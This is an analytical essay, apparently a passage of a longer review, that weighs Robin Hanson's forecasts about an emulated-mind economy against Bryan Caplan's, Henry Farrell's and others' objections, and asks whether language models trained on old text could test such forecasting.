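A model with so little information about its own past is not yet very useful for social science. Text from after the cutoff rarely leaks into the training data, but the leaks are hard to eliminate. TypewriterLM's training data included information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library records dated every volume of some journals by the first. Luo and colleagues leave retrospective forecasting, in which researchers show a model "future" events and study its response, for later work.

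None of these models can stand in for a forecaster in 1700. TypewriterLM's texts date from 1700 to 1913, by which time the industrial era was well under way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and lists others with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Willison, in *MonadGPT*, points to a chatbot that answers in a seventeenth-century style, but its makers adapted it from a modern model whose training data included text about industry. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model trained from scratch on 306 texts composed before 1543. It has under 18 million parameters, can't answer questions, and has probably picked up some later ideas from Victorian editors' notes.

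Lack of text may be the main obstacle. About 60,000 English books from before the early 1700s exist in digital form. If they average 50,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they total 3 billion tokens, about 1% of talkie's training data. That would be enough for a model of 150 million parameters by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, less than half the size of Mr. Chatterbox. Training on the same books several times, or adding Latin, French and Dutch, would help somewhat.

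If somebody builds a good enough 1700 model, testing it with multiple choice would probably work better than asking it for essays. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on old text did best when scored by the probability they gave to the right answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models when writing freely. A tester could therefore describe the steam engine and a lightly governed market to the 1700 model, offer it pairs of outcomes such as large or small families, and measure how the description changes its probabilities. Somebody who hasn't seen the results should choose the outcomes. A good score would support Hanson's premise about what an observer could have derived, but a bad score would be weaker evidence against it, because the model would mostly imitate typical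 writers of 1700 and the premise is about a careful one.

Researchers could try easier versions now, for instance by describing cheap cars or the contraceptive pill to a model whose training data ends in 1913. They could also test economists on a little-known society that adopted a new crop or the horse. The researchers would disguise the names, describe only the technology and the starting conditions, and ask what happened to settlements, families and work. Anthropologists who know the case could then score the answers.

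## Whether the argument carries over to an emulation economy

Even if a careful forecaster in 1700 could have predicted big cities, factories and rising wages from a description of the engines, Hanson still needs the same kind of reasoning to work for ems. Caplan argued through much of June 2016 that it doesn't, starting with growth.

### Monthly doubling

Hanson's book gives two arguments for an economy that doubles every month. One estimates how quickly machines could make copies of themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If they could make the other half as quickly, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. The other argument extrapolates from past jumps in growth.

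In his first review at Econlib, Caplan grants the printer argument some superficial appeal, but he thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to scarce resources, would slow growth. If ems did any crucial job badly, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's growth rate.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He agreed that obstacles probably delayed both eras and would delay ems too. But the first city or nation to overcome them might soon dominate the world, so people would have a strong motive to try.

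Caplan replied, again at Econlib, that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He also accused Hanson of mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed to handle. He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century, but thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling if they did arrive. In a summary at Econlib (2016), he added that the world economy will never double in a year either.

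Hanson's reply defeats the general claim that bottlenecks rule out huge jumps, since that claim would have been wrong twice before. It is a weaker answer to Caplan's point about speed. Industry took about three centuries to grow 800-fold. An em economy that doubled every month would do so in under ten months, and it would have to solve a comparable run of shortages in those months.

Whether an em economy could solve its problems in time depends on who solves them. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through about 83 years in a month, so em engineers and lawyers would have more time to think per doubling than we do. But concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, and ships take weeks to cross an ocean. If humans keep running the courts and planning offices, as Caplan expects, permits will also be issued at human speed.

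The economist Charles Jones (2026) gives a more formal version of the bottleneck objection in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He describes an economy whose tasks complement each other, so that the tasks machines can't do limit how much the others can add to output. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of today's work must stay with humans, and that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of it. Even if all humans moved into that work, output could rise at most tenfold. If output doubled every month, it would reach this limit in a little over three months.

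This objection is weaker against ems than against AI that does some jobs well and others badly, because an em can by definition do any mental work the original person could. It still applies to physical inputs such as ore and concrete. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link, which would be remarkable but far slower than doubling every month.

Caplan also predicted, without surveying them, that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that the economist Anton Korinek warns of a significant growth explosion within three years if AI research becomes fully automated. That isn't a forecast of monthly doubling. Caplan's challenge to find a dissenter also excluded economists with earlier ties to futurism, which makes it hard to meet because almost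 anyone who has studied the question for long can be disqualified.

One in a million still seems much too low for monthly doubling. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* points out that growth has sped up a great deal over history and that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration. Anyone who gives odds that low needs to be nearly certain about which bottlenecks will hold, and Caplan doesn't show that any particular one will.

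Hanson's extrapolation is no better. The past speed-ups of about 250 and 67 times point to a doubling time of three to twelve weeks. The passage Caplan quotes from the book gives a doubling time of one week to one month, which would require speed-ups of 180 to 780 times. Neither Hanson nor Caplan mentions the difference.

Hanson's older work suggests a possible explanation. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) wrote that each era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and that the next era's doubling time might be "measured in days, not years". A hundredfold speed-up from 15 years gives about eight weeks, so he may have started from a shorter current doubling time. Starting from six years, the factors of 250 and 67 give nine days to about five weeks, close to the book's range. This is a guess, but in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message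 from June of that year, Hanson (1998) started from 15 years and got a range of one month to four years.

The one month he finally chose also lies between three and twelve weeks, so the discrepancy barely weakens the book. The looseness is a bigger problem. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, asks what rule of inference the extrapolation rests on. It argues that to predict whether one huge bomb on New York would cause human extinction, we should reason from what such bombs do. By this standard, the printer argument is the better of the two, because it at least describes how an economy could grow that fast.

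### Whom would employers copy?

Hanson often reasons that because ems are copies of people, they will do what people do in the same situation. But he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

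Hanson answered that workers have already varied a lot. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average. Workers in rich countries today also accept being openly ranked and given orders far more than most foragers or farmers would have. We still learn about past people by comparing them with ourselves, so he thinks we could learn about ems the same way even if they were somewhat more submissive.

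Hanson then asked critics, in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, to accept his premises, judge his forecasts by what simple, widely accepted theories imply, and rank him against tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan replied on Econlib, placing him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or even 99.9th for the number of forecasts. Caplan wrote that if ems were robot-like slaves, at least 90% of the details would be wrong.

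Hanson couldn't see why, and listed forecasts that he thought would survive:

- Fast population growth pushes wages down and economic growth up.
- The length of an em's career before retirement depends on its speed.
- Traffic congestion sets the size of cities.
- Delays in virtual meetings depend on how fast the minds run.
- Employers often use "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire.
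- Training gets cheaper, because employers can train a few ems and copy them many times.

The docility objection doesn't seem to affect most of this list, because those items depend on the cost of copying and the speed of signals. Retirement is doubtful, since the owner of an enslaved em could erase it rather than let it retire.

Caplan's case for docility is economic. In *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It), he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them. He also gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. Hanson reviewed the literature for *The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias) and found no data on docility among slaves. Personality research groups docility with passivity, which is associated with both neuroticism and agreeableness. Neurotic people are less productive,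 while agreeable people do somewhat better in most jobs. Caplan later clarified that he meant a large majority of ems, not all of them, and "little human personality" rather than none.

Standard theory does imply that employers would copy whoever produces the most for the cost, including the cost of control, but it doesn't establish what personality that worker would have. Hanson's evidence comes mostly from workers who are free to quit, and Caplan is right that it may not apply to workers who aren't. But Caplan's own answer is a guess that he holds with great confidence.

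### Five random pages

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan limited himself to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he commented on 23 passages from those pages. He agreed with four, called three "very vague, but ok", couldn't judge one and objected to fifteen. He wasn't sure how to score this and settled on "80% wrong".

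In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four passages, including two that he thought Caplan had misread. He counted 12 errors in the remaining 19. Six of the 12 rested on ems being robot-like, and without that assumption, he wrote, Caplan would score him as only 31% wrong. The share depends a lot on the counting:

| Way of counting | Objections | Passages | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
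| All passages | 15 | 23 | 65% |
| Without the vague ones and the one Caplan couldn't judge | 15 | 19 | 79% |
| Hanson's count | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Hanson's count, treating the six robot-like objections as agreement | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Hanson's count, leaving those six passages out | 6 | 13 | 46% |

Caplan may have gotten his 80% from the 79%. The 31% figure favors Hanson, because it assumes that Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six passages.

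Caplan was also reporting what he believes, whereas Hanson asked what standard theory implies given the premises. Where the objections fall is more informative than how many there are. All six robot-like objections are on pages 241 and 304, which deal with clans (groups of copies of the same person), identity and excuses for missing work. Caplan clearly agreed with nothing on those two pages.

He also rejected Hanson's prediction of huge cities, for reasons that have little to do with docility. He argued that telecommuting hasn't made cities much larger and that virtual beings have fewer social reasons to live close together. Hanson repeated his point about signal delays and added that perhaps 20% of ems do physical work. These points explain why ems who work together would live close together, but not why so many need to work together in one place.

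### One theory of wages

Hanson's method works best for forecasting wages. Suppose an em lawyer earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone with a spare computer can then make $9 an hour by running another copy. People keep adding computers and copies until the wage falls to about $1 an hour. Copying a file takes far less than a month, so even an economy that doubles every month can't create jobs faster than copies can fill them. Only hardware limits the number of ems, and factories make more hardware whenever that is profitable.

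Industrial employers couldn't manufacture workers, so they had to compete for people as machines multiplied. Farming economies grew so slowly that population could easily keep up, and wages stayed low. So one theory covers farming, industrial and emulation economies, if we compare how fast workers can multiply with how fast the economy grows.

The argument doesn't predict industrial wages by itself. A forecaster in 1700 would also have needed the later growth rate and a realistic limit on births. The em wage forecast is better supported than the industrial one because ems are by definition quick and cheap to copy. It would also hold if the growth estimate were far off, since copies could still fill every job even if the em economy took ten years to double.

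Woolsey asked at Econlib why anybody would want so many ems, since they don't appear as a side effect of something pleasurable. Hanson had told him that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. This describes the outcome but not the motive, which is the $9. The em population can grow because some owners want more money, even if no em wants it to grow.

Docility hardly matters here, because the owner of an enslaved em would pay no wage but would still pay for its hardware. Law matters much more, because a minimum wage for ems or a cap on copies could keep ems' wages well above subsistence. Hanson assumes light regulation.

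### Farrell and the social climate

Farrell makes a broader objection in an essay at Washington Monthly, arguing that Hanson expects social evolution to converge quickly on efficient outcomes. Farrell sees only limited convergence in real markets, for instance in how firms organise themselves. He thinks politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain this convergence at least as well as efficiency does. Following the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, he wants social science to identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, without predicting a particular one. He also offers a rival picture from the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi, in which emulated minds live in vast hierarchies of exploitation instead of markets.

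Hanson replied to this with his comparison of weather and climate. At Overcoming Bias he added that sampling a range of futures is useful only if it teaches us something about the range. If Farrell expects more hierarchy and less market, he is forecasting the social climate himself. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't answer Farrell's doubt about efficiency. Hanson asks whether Farrell thinks moves away from efficiency are as likely as moves towards it. Farrell needn't think so, because a tendency towards efficiency can be real but slow, and the em era may last only a year or two. Hanson could answer that a typical em would experience two years as 2,000.

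The wage forecast requires little efficiency, only that some owners like money and are free to add copies. Forecasts about how clans govern themselves depend on much more efficiency. The industrial era gives Farrell some support. Around 1850, Britain had free workers, the American South had slaves and Russia had serfs, and all three had railways. The slaves and serfs were legally free by 1900, an apparent convergence that took a civil war in the United States and a tsar's decree in Russia.

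### A different kind of worker

Industry changed where people lived and what they did all day, but they still ate, slept, had children and died, and most of the population eventually joined the industrial economy. A forecaster in 1700 could therefore use what everybody knew about people. An emulation economy would change the workers themselves. Employers could pause an em, speed it up or run a thousand copies of it, and nearly all ems would descend from a small group of people. Hanson himself thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive, and what is true of people on average may not be true of them.

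Some em situations also have no precedent. Nobody has data on how a person gets along with a thousand copies of themselves, or on whether courts would hold each copy to a promise the original made. Hanson has to extrapolate from families, firms and twins, which is reasonable but far from standard theory.

His best defence is that an em's mind is a human mind, so psychology should apply to it better than to any other machine. Alexander doubts that it would stay human, and expects owners to drug and alter ems until they are "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied at Overcoming Bias that breaks, wandering thoughts and even love help people work well, so owners would lose by removing them. A commenter there pointed out that the changes could be small. If one em is altered to do the same work with 10% less computing, its copies can take over an industry. Hanson assumes that nobody knows how to edit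 ems, which would delay this, but the reward for learning how would be enormous.

In the industrial case, reasoning from costs could predict cities and factories but not small families or modern values, even though the workers were ordinary people. It is hard to see why forecasts of em identity and clan life would be more accurate.

### The em premise in 2026

Klein reported that Hanson, when the book appeared, called ems "a good guess" for the source of the next great transition. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) noted that one of the book's most important assumptions was that other kinds of human-level AI would take a long time. That assumption has fared badly, since advanced AI has, by late 2026, come from trained models rather than scanned brains. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects that anyone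 will ever need him to prove a theorem.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from when GPT-3 was still making news, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150, which now looks far too late. He offered to bet that human-level AI wouldn't come within thirty years, and he thought ems were a bit more likely than language models to reach that level first.

Hanson became more confident in the book, however. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an undated post on Overcoming Bias, he put the unconditional chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%. He quotes the book's own figure as at least 5%, although Alexander's review gives 10%. He expected other software to take over jobs gradually, and cheap ems to then win many of them back. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income, he thought the scenario would still be relevant. The 80% is still partly conditional, because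 his claim applies only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk recorded in Puerto Rico.

All this makes the scenario less likely, but it doesn't weaken the derivations, because the forecasts are conditional on the scenario. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed Huygens's gunpowder engine would have been wrong about the engine but could still have derived the factory. Hanson applies his growth argument to any human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a worker. The chapters that depend on ems having human minds are harder to apply to other kinds of AI.

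One weakness of the method is that the effects of ems depend on what else exists when they arrive. If a trained model can do legal work for less than it costs to run an em lawyer, nobody will hire the em at a wage that covers its hardware. Hanson's wage theory would still be correct, but it would apply to few em lawyers.
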